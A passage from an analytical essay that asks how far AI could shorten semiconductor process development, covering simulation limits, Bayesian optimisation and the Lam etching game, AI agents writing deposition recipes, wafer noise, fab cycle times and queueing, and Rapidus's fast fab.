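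Models that learn from data instead of physics can pick up such effects, but they need a lot of data, and Wong gives three reasons why little is available. Chipmakers keep their data secret. Examples of defects are scarce because few wafers are made while a process is new, and few defects occur once it is mature. Most importantly, a model that linked defects to electrical behaviour would need a three-dimensional map of the inside of each device, which is almost impossible to get. Companies could pool their data, but Adam Schafer of Athinia, a data-sharing company that sells a solution to this problem, says in SEMI's *Building the Digital Twin Backbone* that the main obstacle is trust, not algorithms.

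Banad and Sharif (2026) think, in *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing*, that more data would not be enough. They discuss generative models, which produce new masks, recipes or pictures of defects that resemble those in their training data. They write that a picture that is 95% realistic is useful, but a recipe that is 95% valid is scrap. They also warn about inspection software that learns from artificial pictures of defects, because real defects change when a supplier or a chamber part changes and the artificial ones do not.

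Banad and Sharif's solution is to build the physics into the network so that it cannot generate anything impossible. In one study they cite, this let a program design an optical device with about a third as many simulations as the best conventional method. But four of their five main examples are masks or optical devices, for which the equations are known, and the fifth is a device model. None involves etching or deposition. They also accept that every generated recipe would still have to pass the usual tests before production.

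Finally, 박 reports that Kim told the Seoul audience that models stay accurate for a much shorter time in chipmaking than in other industries, because chipmakers bring in new equipment and materials with each year's products. Kim's company is itself investing heavily in simulation. The short life of these models is probably the strongest objection to relying on simulation for process development, since a new node is by definition one for which nobody has data yet.

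### The comparison with proteins

Protein structure is the best-known case of calculation replacing experiments. A laboratory used to need months or years to find the shape of one protein. AlphaFold now predicts most shapes in minutes or hours, often about as accurately as a measurement. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over five decades and placed in a free public archive, and it doesn't simulate how a protein folds. It also used hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Two positions in a protein that tend to change together from one species to another probably touch, so the sequences in effect recorded the results of a huge number of experiments that no laboratory had to run. Since 1994, a regular blind contest had also shown which prediction methods worked.

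Unlike protein research, chipmaking has no public data archive, no contest on unseen wafers and no evolutionary record to learn from. Its data also go out of date. A protein measured in 1985 folds the same way today, but an etch rate from 1985 is worthless for a material that did not exist then. Fabs do record enormous amounts of data, but a production line repeats the same recipe thousands of times, so engineers learn a great deal about small drifts around one setting and almost nothing about settings they never chose. Wong reports that a network his group built to extrapolate covered a parameter range only about four times the volume of its training range. With five parameters, that would be about a third wider for each one.

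Even AlphaFold is much less reliable at predicting what a single mutation does to a protein than at predicting the protein's structure. Predicting the effect of a mutation is closer to what an engineer needs, which is to know what will happen when one process setting changes.

Force fields come closest to having AlphaFold's advantages. DFT can produce training data in any quantity, and much of it is public. Oh and colleagues drew on more than ten open collections. The data also stay valid from one fab to the next, because a silicon-oxygen bond is the same in all of them. These advantages may explain why general force fields have improved quickly while models of whole etch chambers have not. A large chipmaker could run wafers just to find out which recipes fail and build a private archive from the results, but this would use up the wafers that simulation is supposed to save.

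### How exact a simulation has to be

A simulation can still save wafers by ruling out bad options. Lam Research's engineers have modelled a possible future design that stacks the two types of transistor every logic circuit needs, one on top of the other. *How Self-Aligned CFET Technology Could Extend CMOS Scaling Beyond 10 Angstroms* reports that one way of aligning them makes memory cells smaller and leaves more room for error. Such a model can be off by several nanometres and still rank two designs correctly.

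Wong's diodes also somewhat support the idea that a better engineer could get more out of old measurements. One analysis of the measured curves had implied layers metres thick, and the group got sensible answers from the same kind of curve by changing only the analysis. Simulators also contain faults that can be found without running wafers. In the published version of Lee and Choudhary's force field, the forces jumped whenever a bond stretched past a certain length, and a simulated box of water heated from room temperature to more than 7,000 kelvin within a picosecond. They traced the jump to a cutoff with no smoothing, retrained the network on one desk-side computer, and the heating disappeared. An AI that did such work in minutes, for every simulator a company owned, would probably make all of them considerably better.

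However, skill cannot make up for missing measurements. Wong points out that many different transistors give the same electrical curve, so a perfect theorist with only the curve could not tell them apart. The theorist could work out which extra measurement would distinguish them, but somebody would have to make it.

A hypothetical example shows how much an imperfect simulator could help. Suppose a team has to make two choices in sequence, with ten options for each, and only one of the 100 combinations is right. Normally this takes two rounds. Suppose the simulator passes the right combination 80% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. That leaves about 21 combinations to test, which fit into one pod of 25 wafers. Four times out of five, the team finishes in one round instead of two. If the simulator rejects the right combination, the team loses a round and has to start again.

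The same simulator helps much less with four choices, because it passes about 2,000 of the 10,000 combinations, far too many for a pod. Fitting four rounds into 25 wafers would require a simulator that wrongly passes only about one combination in 400. It would also have to be that accurate for materials and recipes that no fab has tried, where today's simulators are weakest.

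## Choosing better experiments and running more at once

An etcher has about ten adjustable settings, including pressure, plasma powers, gas flows and temperature. If each setting can take twenty values, the machine has 20^10 possible recipes, or about 10 trillion. Gottscho (2024), speaking as a Lam Research executive in the talk *Big data, little data, and virtual twins*, estimates that one laboratory trial takes half a day and costs $1,000. At that rate, one machine would need about 14 billion years to try every recipe. In the summary of another talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, he puts the actual number of recipes above 100 trillion.

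Engineers usually manage with about a hundred trials, because many different recipes work and similar recipes tend to give similar results. But the second premise of the physical-iteration argument is that the trials must happen in successive rounds, and that even a superb engineer could not skip many of them. An AI might need fewer rounds if it chose each trial better, which would also save wafers. It might also run more trials at once, which would save time but use more wafers.

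### How Bayesian optimisation works

The standard software method for choosing trials is Bayesian optimisation. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the basic loop:

1. Run a few recipes and give each result a score.
2. Fit a model that predicts the score of every untried recipe, and also how far off each prediction could be.
3. Calculate how much each untried recipe is worth trying.
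4. Run the best candidate.
5. Add its score to the data and go back to step 2.

Step 2 usually uses a Gaussian process, a model that assumes similar recipes give similar scores. Its predictions are therefore precise near tested recipes and very uncertain far from them.

For step 3, a common rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, counting zero whenever it fails to beat it. If the model predicts a score μ with uncertainty σ, and the best score so far is b, then

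expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. Suppose the best recipe so far scored 80. The model predicts 81 for recipe A, give or take 1, and 78 for recipe B, give or take 6. The expected improvement is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the program tries B. B's predicted score is below the current best, but its wider uncertainty gives it a fair chance of scoring much higher.

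In this form, the method runs one trial at a time, so each choice uses everything learned so far. That keeps the number of wafers low, but every wafer needs its own round.

### Lam Research's etching game

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known comparison of such software with engineers, which took the form of a game. Players had to etch a hole about 200 nanometres wide and 2,500 deep into silicon dioxide, using 11 controls on a simulated etcher. After each attempt they saw a cross-section of the hole and six measurements, such as its depth, its width at the top and how much mask was left. All six had to fall within set limits.

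Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and microscopy, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the tool, however many recipes it contained. The player who met the target at the lowest cost won. Random guessing was unlikely to succeed, because only about one of 35,000 random recipes (0.003%) met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also took part. The engineers improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet all six limits at once. They changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes, and submitted an average of four recipes at a time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best of them reached the target for $105,000. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor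 Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that a senior engineer needed 84 trials. At the game's prices, those trials would cost $84,000, leaving $21,000 for 21 batches.

Kanarik and colleagues then ran three versions of Bayesian optimisation 100 times each. Each attempt started with 32 random recipes and continued one recipe at a time. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the expert's. The researchers stopped all but one of the others at $105,000, and that one eventually reached the target at $739,000.

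The algorithms did badly because they began with no knowledge of etching, while the engineers already had a rough idea of what each control did. With 11 settings, even a choice of "high" or "low" for each gives 2,048 combinations, and 32 random recipes cover very few of them. A recipe that clogs the hole or uses up the mask also gives little hint of where a good one might be. The rule of one recipe per batch raised the algorithms' costs, but it does not explain the result. The $739,000 run used about 385 recipes, which would still have cost about $480,000 in batches of four.

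Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. The engineer handed over all the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. A random recipe within those ranges was about 90 times as likely to meet the target as one from the original ranges. Handing over very early usually cost more than having the engineer finish alone. At the best handover point, the median cost with the best algorithm was $52,000, about half what the engineer spent alone. Handing over later cost more, because the algorithm would have chosen the extra trials better than the engineer did. Experience helped very little in the final stage, which required small changes to many settings at once.

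Keren Kanarik told an interviewer, in Silicon Semiconductor's *A hybrid approach optimises semiconductor process development* (2023), that halving the cost might roughly halve the time. The game's prices suggest a much smaller saving in rounds. An engineer who sends four recipes at a time spends $5,000 a round, while an algorithm that sends one spends $2,000. If the engineer had spent $20,000 before the handover, that would be 4 rounds, and the algorithm's $32,000 would pay for 16 more, making 20 in total, compared with the expert's 21. Handing over after $10,000 would give 23 rounds, and handing over after $30,000 would give 17. The hybrid method therefore saved many wafers but probably few rounds, and the formula for development time counts only rounds.

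The game covered a single etch step, so the recipe did not have to work with the steps before and after it or produce a working transistor. Lam's team adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the trends in real etching data, but the simulator had none of the drift or variation between wafers that a real etcher has. Lam chose a simulation over real wafers to keep noise out of the comparison. The software may also have been at a disadvantage, because it did not use the cross-sections that the engineers could see. Kanarik said in the interview that Lam was already using the approach on real processes with good results, but she gave no figures.

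### Agents and automated laboratories

The 2023 algorithms lacked knowledge, and language models pick up a good deal of it from textbooks and papers. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested agents built on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on atomic layer deposition, which grows a film by letting two gases react with a surface in turn. The agent had to find how long to let in each gas to fill the surface without wasting time. It took 5 to 26 trials on average, in two to eight rounds, depending on the process and the starting guess. An earlier program based on a Gaussian process had needed almost ten times as many trials, though it was also setting the pauses between the gases.

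The reactor in this test was a short set of equations, and the agent had only two numbers to find. Its answers varied a lot from run to run. In 30 runs, Yanguas-Gil added an unwanted reaction that kept the film growing for as long as the gas flowed, and the agent noticed it in only 14. In most of the runs where it missed the reaction, the agent had not tried long enough exposures. Newer models would probably do better, but the mistake shows that the choice of trials can hide a problem.

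Gu and colleagues reached the target in Lam's etching game in five rounds, compared with at least 20 for the hybrid method. They first trained a network on an emulator, a fast imitation of the etcher, to work out which recipe would produce a desired hole. They then corrected the network with results from the "machine", which was itself a computer model. The five rounds exclude the data needed to train the emulator, which in a real laboratory would have to come from earlier wafers or a physics simulator. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how many wafers the method would save, but it suggests that learning beforehand can eliminate most rounds.

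Two groups have worked with real machines. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude models wrote recipes for a sputtering machine, which knocks atoms off a target and onto a surface, to make a mirror of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent took the deposition rates from the laboratory's records, and the pairs in its first two mirrors came out about 20% too thick. The carbon was depositing 30% faster than recorded. The agent used the measurements to work out new rates and a delay at the start of each layer, and the error fell to 2.26%. A second correction reduced it to 0.79%.

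Fixing a badly wrong calibration took three rounds, and the agent's computing cost $42. But the agent kept using a rate from thin ruthenium layers for a much thicker bottom layer, which came out a third too thin, although it had measurements that showed the problem. People loaded the samples, made the measurements and set most of the conditions. In one run, the machine deposited an entire mirror onto an empty holder because the operator had forgotten the sample. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, though the paper lists 16 faults in the software and its surroundings.

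In *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) at the Japanese telecoms company NTT used Bayesian optimisation to grow films of gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. The program controlled the temperature, the power and two gas flows. After seven starting runs it chose 59 more, and the best film came on run 56. The group scored each film by how much light it absorbed at energies where a perfect crystal would absorb almost none, so lower scores are better. The best film scored 182, compared with the previous record of 280 for sputtered films, and repeating the recipe gave 184. A robot moved the wafers inside the machine, but people loaded them five at a time and carried the finished films to the optical instrument.

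The group then drew simple rules from the data, such as setting the temperature first because it mattered most. According to Penkov and colleagues, a person who followed these rules got down to 163, better than the optimiser did. An AI that understood the results might have found that film much earlier than run 56.

### Running more trials in each round

Running more wafers at once can reduce the number of rounds a team needs. Suppose a team needs to find the right etch time to within 1% of the possible range, a longer etch always makes a deeper hole, and each wafer shows only whether the hole is too deep or too shallow. With one wafer per round, each result halves the range, so the team needs seven rounds and seven wafers. With nine wafers per round, at evenly spaced etch times, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so the team needs two rounds and 18 wafers. With 99 wafers, it needs only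 one round.

This stops working when there are many settings. Testing every combination of ten settings at ten values each in one round would take 10 billion wafers. Statisticians partly solved this in the 1940s with a design that measures the separate effects of up to 11 settings in 12 runs, which fit into half a pod of wafers. Each setting is high in six runs and low in the other six, and the runs are balanced so that the effects of the other settings cancel out. But the design assumes that each setting acts independently and that its effect is roughly a straight line. In the NTT data, a straight-line model explained only 11% of the variation, because films were usually best at an intermediate value of each setting. An engineer who expected this would also test intermediate values, which would take more wafers.

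Bayesian optimisation can also choose several trials at once. Without an adjustment, the program would pick nearly the same recipe for all of them, because it would have no new results between choices. A common remedy is to assume that the first trial gave the predicted result, update the model, and then choose the next. Wakabayashi and Otsuka also cover methods for laboratories where trials finish at different times. Each choice rests on less information than if the trials ran one at a time, so the process usually takes more trials but fewer rounds.

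For a single step, tool time is a bigger obstacle than money. Ten thousand etch trials would cost $10 million at Gottscho's price, which a leading chipmaker could afford for an important step. At half a day each, they would occupy 14 etchers for a year. Measurement could take even longer, since Gottscho allows 12 to 120 hours per cycle for collecting electron microscope images of deep holes. He thinks measuring the holes in real time could make the cycle 100 times shorter. An AI could make better use of existing tools, but running more trials in parallel would still require more tools and laboratory space. Lam Research is adding laboratory space in Oregon, according to *Lam’s Oregon Lab Expansion Launches to Accelerate AI Chip Innovation*.

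*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that yields improve through deliberate efforts to improve them, not through high production volume alone. A fab that ran twice as many test wafers would not learn twice as fast if the extra wafers were used on questions the team had already answered.

### Splits, short loops and questions that have to wait

Engineers already run many experiments in parallel, usually with a wafer split like the one between two oxide recipes in the earlier leaking-transistor example. A pod can be split more than once. If half of the wafers get a denser oxide, and half of each group later get a longer etch, the pod contains four groups of about six wafers. One pass then tests both changes and shows whether the longer etch helps only with the denser oxide. A third split would make eight groups of about three wafers.

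Engineers can use short loops to answer narrower questions sooner. They can check a film's thickness the same day by depositing it on a blank wafer and measuring it. They can find out whether thin wires break by building two layers of wiring with no transistors underneath. The etching game imitated a short loop, and the mirror and gallium oxide experiments were in effect short loops, since each involved only a few steps.

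Engineers can run two experiments at the same time if the result of one would not change the design of the other. Five candidate oxides can go through the fab together. The team that tunes the upper wiring usually doesn't need to wait for the team that tunes the transistor, because the two affect each other only weakly, mostly through heat. But the right polish depends on which oxide is chosen. A team could tune a polish for each of the five candidates before choosing, then discard four. That would waste engineers' time, but it might make sense for an AI that could easily do the extra work. The tuning would still take five times as many wafers and five times as much polishing time.

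Experiments are hardest to run early when nobody has foreseen the problem. When a finished wafer fails in an unexpected way, engineers have to examine it before they know what to try. For example, TSMC could not have run a split to fix its spun-on glass before the chips began to fail.

Starting wafers more often does not remove this limit. Suppose a full pass takes ten weeks and a team starts a new pod every week. After the first ten weeks, results arrive weekly, but each new pod can use only the results of pods started at least ten weeks earlier. In a year the team starts 52 pods but can complete only five successive rounds in which each pod builds on the finished results of the one before. The team can do somewhat better by using measurements taken along the way to change steps that a pod has not yet reached. It can also hold spare wafers just before the step it is working on, so that tests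 of new ideas skip the earlier steps, although some surfaces deteriorate while they wait.

For a single recipe, the second premise looks weak. The best engineer in Lam's game needed about 21 rounds, and much of what those rounds taught could have been known at the start. An AI that combined a good engineer's knowledge with an algorithm's ability to change all the settings together, and sent off a full pod each round, might need three or four. But recipe searches mostly run in short loops alongside the main flow, so finishing them sooner shortens development only when full-flow wafers would otherwise wait for the recipe. Chiang's count of about six learning cycles per generation excluded short loops. Those six cycles exist largely to reveal problems that short loops miss, and no experiment in this section tested how many of the cycles a better experimenter could skip.

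Some researchers expect simulation to take over much of this work. *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* predicts that the speed of learning will depend less on the number of splits than on how far engineers can trust virtual experiments, and that they will use real wafers sparingly, for calibration. That would reduce the number of candidates in each round, but it would remove the surprises only if the simulator already modeled their causes.

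### How noise limits what one experiment teaches

Two wafers made with the same recipe never come out identical. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, used yield data from five chip plants to study how this variation, or noise, interferes with experiments. He argued that plants with less noise can learn more from each experiment, and made the same point about split-lot experiments in *The impact of process noise on VLSI process improvement* (1995).

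The arithmetic is discouraging. Say that yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that a new recipe really does raise it by 3. The team compares 12 wafers of each kind. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

6 × √(2/12) = 2.4 points

The better recipe will then look worse than the old one about one time in nine. If the engineers guard against false alarms by adopting a change only when the difference exceeds two standard errors, they will miss this improvement almost four times out of five. To catch it four times out of five, they need about 65 wafers with each recipe. Halving the plant's noise would reduce that to about 16, because the number of wafers needed is proportional to the square of the noise.

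Noise also limits how many experiments can share a pod, since splitting it into more groups leaves fewer wafers in each comparison. With the same precaution, about two of every 100 useless changes will look like improvements, so a team that tests a great many changes will be fooled by some of them.

An AI could reduce the noise without changing the machines, because the fab records some of the causes. If one chamber always etches a little deeper, or films get thinner as the time since the last cleaning grows, software can subtract the effect before comparing the groups. Explaining half of the variance this way would halve the number of wafers needed. Engineers already do this, but an AI could check every tool that each wafer passed through. But fabs do not record everything. Kanarik warned in the interview that running the same recipe three years apart would probably give different results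 because of hidden variables.

Dealing with noise mostly requires more wafers, not more rounds of experiments, because 65 wafers can go through the line together as easily as 12 if the fab has room. But running more wafers on the same day doesn't reveal slow drift, because they share the state of the machine. Penkov and colleagues deposited two mirrors from one recipe three hours apart, and the layers agreed to within 0.8% although both were about 20% too thick. Repeating the experiment that afternoon would have made the wrong answer look more certain. To find out whether a recipe still works after a month of wear and cleaning, a team has to run it across a month, unless it can find chambers already in those conditions.

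## How fast a wafer can pass through a fab

A team could finish sooner with fewer rounds or shorter ones. A 2-nanometre wafer typically takes 120 days to pass through a busy factory, but it spends most of that time waiting for machines that are working on other wafers. The third premise of the physical-iteration argument, that each round has a long minimum duration, relies on cycle times like this one, which include the waiting.

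### Days per mask layer

Some chips have far more layers than others, so engineers compare fabs by dividing the cycle time by the number of mask layers. A wafer with 40 mask layers that takes 60 days has a cycle time of 1.5 days per layer.

In 2017 Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that fabs averaged 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best managed 0.8. EmbeddedRelated cites Berkeley surveys that found 1.8 to 3.3 days at logic fabs in the early 1990s and 1.4 to 2.8 days at five fabs around 2000. Fabs have become roughly twice as fast per layer since the early 1990s, but the number of layers has grown even faster, so a wafer now takes longer to pass through.

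Chipmakers rarely publish current figures, but rough estimates are possible. SemiAnalysis put the cycle time of TSMC's 5-nanometre process at about three months. Outsiders estimate that the process uses 75 to 81 masks, which implies 1.1 to 1.2 days per layer. If a 2-nanometre process has 80 to 100 layers, a 120-day cycle time works out to 1.2 to 1.5 days per layer. Both figures suggest that Leachman's averages are still about right. According to Semiconductor Engineering, cycle times are longest when a process is new, which is when a development team most needs them to be short.

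### Working time and waiting time

A process with 80 layers, at one day per layer, takes 80 days. If wafers spend three quarters of that time in queues, processing takes only 20 days, and no scheduling could get the wafers through in less time than that on the same machines and recipes.

The share of time that wafers spend waiting is uncertain. In *Durations of process steps*, a thread on the industry forum SemiWiki, the blogger jms_embedded asked members how long each step takes. One of them, who had studied cycle times for an industry consortium in the 1990s, replied that wafers usually take 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as they would in an empty fab. For the 80-day example, the minimum would then be 23 to 32 days. A second thread by jms_embedded, *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time*, uses published ratios to estimate 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer, which is 17 to 53 days for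 80 layers. The upper end assumes a slow fab. These are forum estimates, but they agree that wafers that spend months in a fab need only weeks of processing.

The minimum time for a single wafer is lower still, because wafers travel in lots of 25 and none can leave a machine's loading port until all are done. In Leachman's example, a scanner needs one minute per wafer but may keep the lot for 45 minutes. If the wafers come out a minute apart, the first is ready 24 minutes before the last, so a wafer travelling alone would need only about 21 minutes, mostly for the coating and baking before and after the exposure.

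### Why busy machines have long queues

Queues form in a fab because lots arrive in bunches, jobs vary in length, and machines stop without warning. Without this variation, a machine could work nearly all day without a queue. One SemiWiki member described the stops as minor faults rather than breakdowns, but somebody still has to intervene. A machine that works 90% of the time has little spare time to clear the queue left by each interruption, so the next interruption often begins before the queue has gone.

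The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for this in 1961. For one machine, the average time a job spends there, including the wait, is

time = S × (1 + V × u / (1 − u))

S is the processing time and u is utilisation, the fraction of time the machine is busy. V measures irregularity. It is the average of two squared ratios: the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and the same ratio for processing times. V is 0 for a perfectly regular line and 1 for what engineers consider ordinary variability, in which jobs arrive as randomly as telephone calls and their processing times vary as much as the lengths of calls.

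The table gives the time at a machine as a multiple of the processing time. The last column is for ten identical machines that share one queue, and it uses a longer formula.

| Utilisation | One machine, ordinary variability | One machine, half the variability | Ten machines, ordinary variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 10.5 | 2.7 |

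Large fabs own many machines of each kind, so they can run them hard without wafers taking ten times the minimum time. Wafers still take longer than the last column shows, because engineers often approve only some of the machines in a group for a particular step, and a long breakdown is much more disruptive than ordinary variability.

INFICON's *Rethinking Cycle Time Drivers in High-Mix Semiconductor Fabs* compared this kind of theory with a year and a half of records from a real fab. Variation in processing time had the strongest correlation with cycle time, but it was only 0.13, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Utilisation had a correlation of −0.10, so busier machines tended to have slightly shorter cycle times, the opposite of what the formula predicts. INFICON, which sells software to fabs, suggests this is because managers send extra staff to machines as they get busier. The formula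 assumes that nothing else changes, which was not the case in this fab. Still, the study gives reason to distrust any precise forecast of how much time a lower load would save.

An AI that managed the flow of lots through a fab could reduce V by spacing out arrivals, predicting some breakdowns from sensor readings and matching machines so that each can do more kinds of step. At 90% utilisation on a single machine, halving V takes the multiple from 10 to 5.5. By Little's law, the average time a lot spends in the whole fab equals the number of lots inside divided by the number that finish per month. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a fab that holds 12,000 lots and finishes 4,000 a month, so each lot spends three months there on average. An AI that maintained the same output with 6,000 lots inside would halve the cycle time.

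Fabs already use scheduling software, so they already have part of the gain from better scheduling. One SemiWiki member thought a good scheduler should easily get cycle time below 2.5 times the minimum when nothing is going wrong, but added that any wafer is in the fab for about two months, and things go wrong on some of those days. Better scheduling also helps ordinary production lots most, because development teams have other ways to avoid the queue.

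### Paying to jump the queue

Fabs usually speed up wafers by making them a priority lot, or hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at every machine. This removes most of the wait, but each machine must still finish the lot it is already processing. At a single machine with 90% utilisation and ordinary variability, a priority lot waits about 0.9 processing times on average, for a total of 1.9 processing times instead of 10. To remove the remaining wait, the fab has to keep the next machine empty until the lot arrives. Staff may also carry the most urgent lots between machines by hand.

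Priority lots have long moved through fabs much faster than normal ones. EmbeddedRelated collected the memories of people who worked for the computer maker Commodore in the early 1980s, when its chips had about seven mask layers. A normal run took several weeks, but a production engineer recalled that the fab could finish one in as little as four days in an emergency.

A member of jms_embedded's second thread said that fabs take at least 30 days off cycle times of more than 100 days on recent processes. Another member called hot lots, which get priority over other lots, a fab manager's nightmare. According to this member, speeding up one lot by 30 days delays tens of others by a few days each, leaves machines idle for hours so that they are ready for it, and requires many people to sign off.

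A chip designer in jms_embedded's first thread gave the clearest price, saying their company had recently paid TSMC an extra $2.5 million to get a 5-nanometre lot ten days sooner. The designer put this at less than a fifth of the mask cost and less than a twentieth of the chip's development cost, and said that each line has only a few such slots a month. Another member, in *Durations of process steps*, suspected that some of the money had paid for quicker mask production. The posts are anonymous, but the designer had little reason to invent the payment.

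At that price, finishing each of ten rounds ten days sooner would save 100 days and cost $25 million, which is very little for a new process. A chipmaker that develops a process in its own fab would delay other production instead of paying this fee, and the leading companies very likely already give their development lots priority. The 120-day figure therefore probably overstates how long their rounds take and how much time an AI could save by shortening the wait.

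Giving lots priority works only for a minority of them, because urgent lots also queue behind each other. The alternative is to run the whole development line below full load. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low utilisation can run at "raw processing times", with almost no queues.

The cost of shortening queues with spare machines can be estimated for the most expensive machine, the EUV scanner. Before TSMC's 3-nanometre process went into volume production, SemiAnalysis estimated that ten scanners at $150 million each could handle about 15,000 wafers a month, with 30 to 35 exposures per wafer. That is 1,500 wafers per scanner. If a development line with one scanner starts 1,350 wafers a month, the scanner is busy 90% of the time. Exposing a lot takes about 22 minutes per visit, but with ordinary variability, queueing lengthens the visit to nearly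 four hours. With a second scanner, each is busy 45% of the time and a visit takes 28 minutes. Over 30 to 35 visits, the extra $150 million saves four to five days per round.

Shortening a wafer's whole trip through the fab would also take spare etchers, deposition chambers and measuring tools, most of which cost far less than a scanner. Adding all this spare equipment is a matter of budget. An AI could work out which spare machine would save the most time, but a competent engineer with a simulation of the fab can already make a good attempt at that.

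### Rapidus's fast fab

*Up and Running with Rapidus* (Koike, 2025) compares processing times at a conventional fab with those the Japanese start-up Rapidus expects at its own. A standard lot takes 120 days at the conventional fab and should take 50 at Rapidus, while a top-priority lot takes 50 days at the conventional fab and should take 15 at Rapidus. Atsuyoshi Koike, the company's chief executive, labelled the figures as in-house research data.

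Most of the time saving is supposed to come from ending batch processing. Conventional fabs heat or coat many wafers together in furnaces. Each lot waits until there are enough others to fill the furnace, and the lots then all reach the next machine at once and form a new queue. Rapidus processes every wafer one at a time. It is also replacing the usual overhead rail cars with a grid modelled on automated warehouses, and an AI system is meant to manage the traffic.

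Single-wafer machines also make experiments on one step much faster. The second SemiWiki thread gives the example of a six-hour furnace step. Testing every combination of three settings at three levels each would take 27 runs, or nearly a week of furnace time. A single-wafer machine that took five minutes per wafer would finish all 27 in a little over two hours.

The idea is much older than Rapidus. Ishimaru (2024), in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, showed a simulation that Koike published in 2000, in which cycle times were 40% shorter in an all-single-wafer fab and apparently 60% shorter when the lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. Rapidus now promises a 58% cut, from 120 days to 50. Since the idea has been available for a quarter of a century, cost is a better explanation than lack of intelligence for why the industry did not adopt it. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker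 Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that some single-wafer machines process fewer wafers per hour than batch machines, and that the equipment costs more. It also suggests that production cycle times could get longer, which would happen if Rapidus bought too few machines. Rapidus plans to pass the cost on to customers. AsiaAI.FYI's *Rapidus's 2nm Strategy* (2026) calls this "Shinkansen pricing", after the Japanese bullet trains on which passengers pay extra for speed.

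Rapidus has shown that it can move wafers quickly. Its first lot entered the line on 16 June 2025 and, by Koike's account, spent 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes in wafer processing. Testing took almost as long, and Koike dated the results to 10 July, 24 days after the lot entered the line. Converge Digest's figure of twelve days for the first working transistors leaves out the testing. Koike did not say how many layers the lot had. A transistor test needs only a little wiring, so the lot may have skipped most of the upper layers, and the new fab had hardly any other wafers competing for its tools. The result supports the claim that queues cause most of the delay, but it is weak evidence of how fast a full process would run in a busy fab.

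The fast line has not kept Rapidus on schedule. In August 2026, Koike said that preparations for mass production were going to plan. In November, Bloomberg reported that the company had still not made a working cell of SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor, although its plan required one by the summer. 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg report, explains that the transistors in a memory cell must match each other very closely, so the cell is a much harder test of a process than a single transistor. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) also describes working transistors but no working memory. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December report by Nikkei Asia that Rapidus had put off its high-end chips to fiscal 2028 or later. The company blames growing customer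 demands for the delay and still plans to start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028.

Sixteen months passed between the first transistors and the Bloomberg report, enough time for nearly ten successive rounds at 50 days each, or more than 30 at 15 days. Either the real rounds took much longer than advertised, or Rapidus ran many and still did not find the problem. In the second case, Rapidus was held back by not knowing what to change, and a superhuman engineer might have helped a great deal. But Rapidus is a poor test of fast wafers in general, because it is a new company with a new fab and a process from elsewhere. TSMC's engineers might have learned much more from the same rounds.

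### What sets the minimum

Even without queues, a wafer has to go through every step. Apple's A17 Pro requires 1,900 steps, so a wafer that finished in 15 days would average about 11 minutes per step, including the move to the next machine. To go much faster, a fab would need shorter or fewer steps.

Exposure takes up little of a wafer's time in the fab. At SemiAnalysis's rate, thirty-five EUV exposures take about half an hour per wafer in total. Scanners delay wafers mainly because they are so expensive that fabs keep them busy, which creates queues. An AI could not shorten the exposures much, because a smaller dose of light makes random printing failures more common.

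According to the SemiWiki members, ion implanters and scanners process hundreds of wafers an hour and polishers 60 to 80, while furnaces, some etches and deposition of one atomic layer at a time take much longer. The deepest etches in memory chips can take an hour per wafer. Handling also takes time, because a wafer enters a vacuum machine through a small airlock that has to be pumped out, and after an etch it needs time to give off trapped gas.

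A superhuman AI that had to use existing machines could shorten some of these steps by changing the recipes. In atomic layer deposition, each cycle lays down a fraction of an atomic layer. A film that needs 50 cycles of six seconds takes five minutes, and shortening each cycle to four seconds would save 100 seconds. But the gas needs time to reach the bottom of every narrow trench, and the machine must flush it out before letting in the next one, which limits how short a cycle can be. Higher temperatures speed up reactions steeply, but they also speed up damage to the layers already on the wafer. Etchers can fire more or faster ions, though this risks distorting the hole and damaging the mask above it. There may be a lot of room to improve recipes that engineers chose years ago and never had time to revisit, but nobody outside the fabs knows how much.

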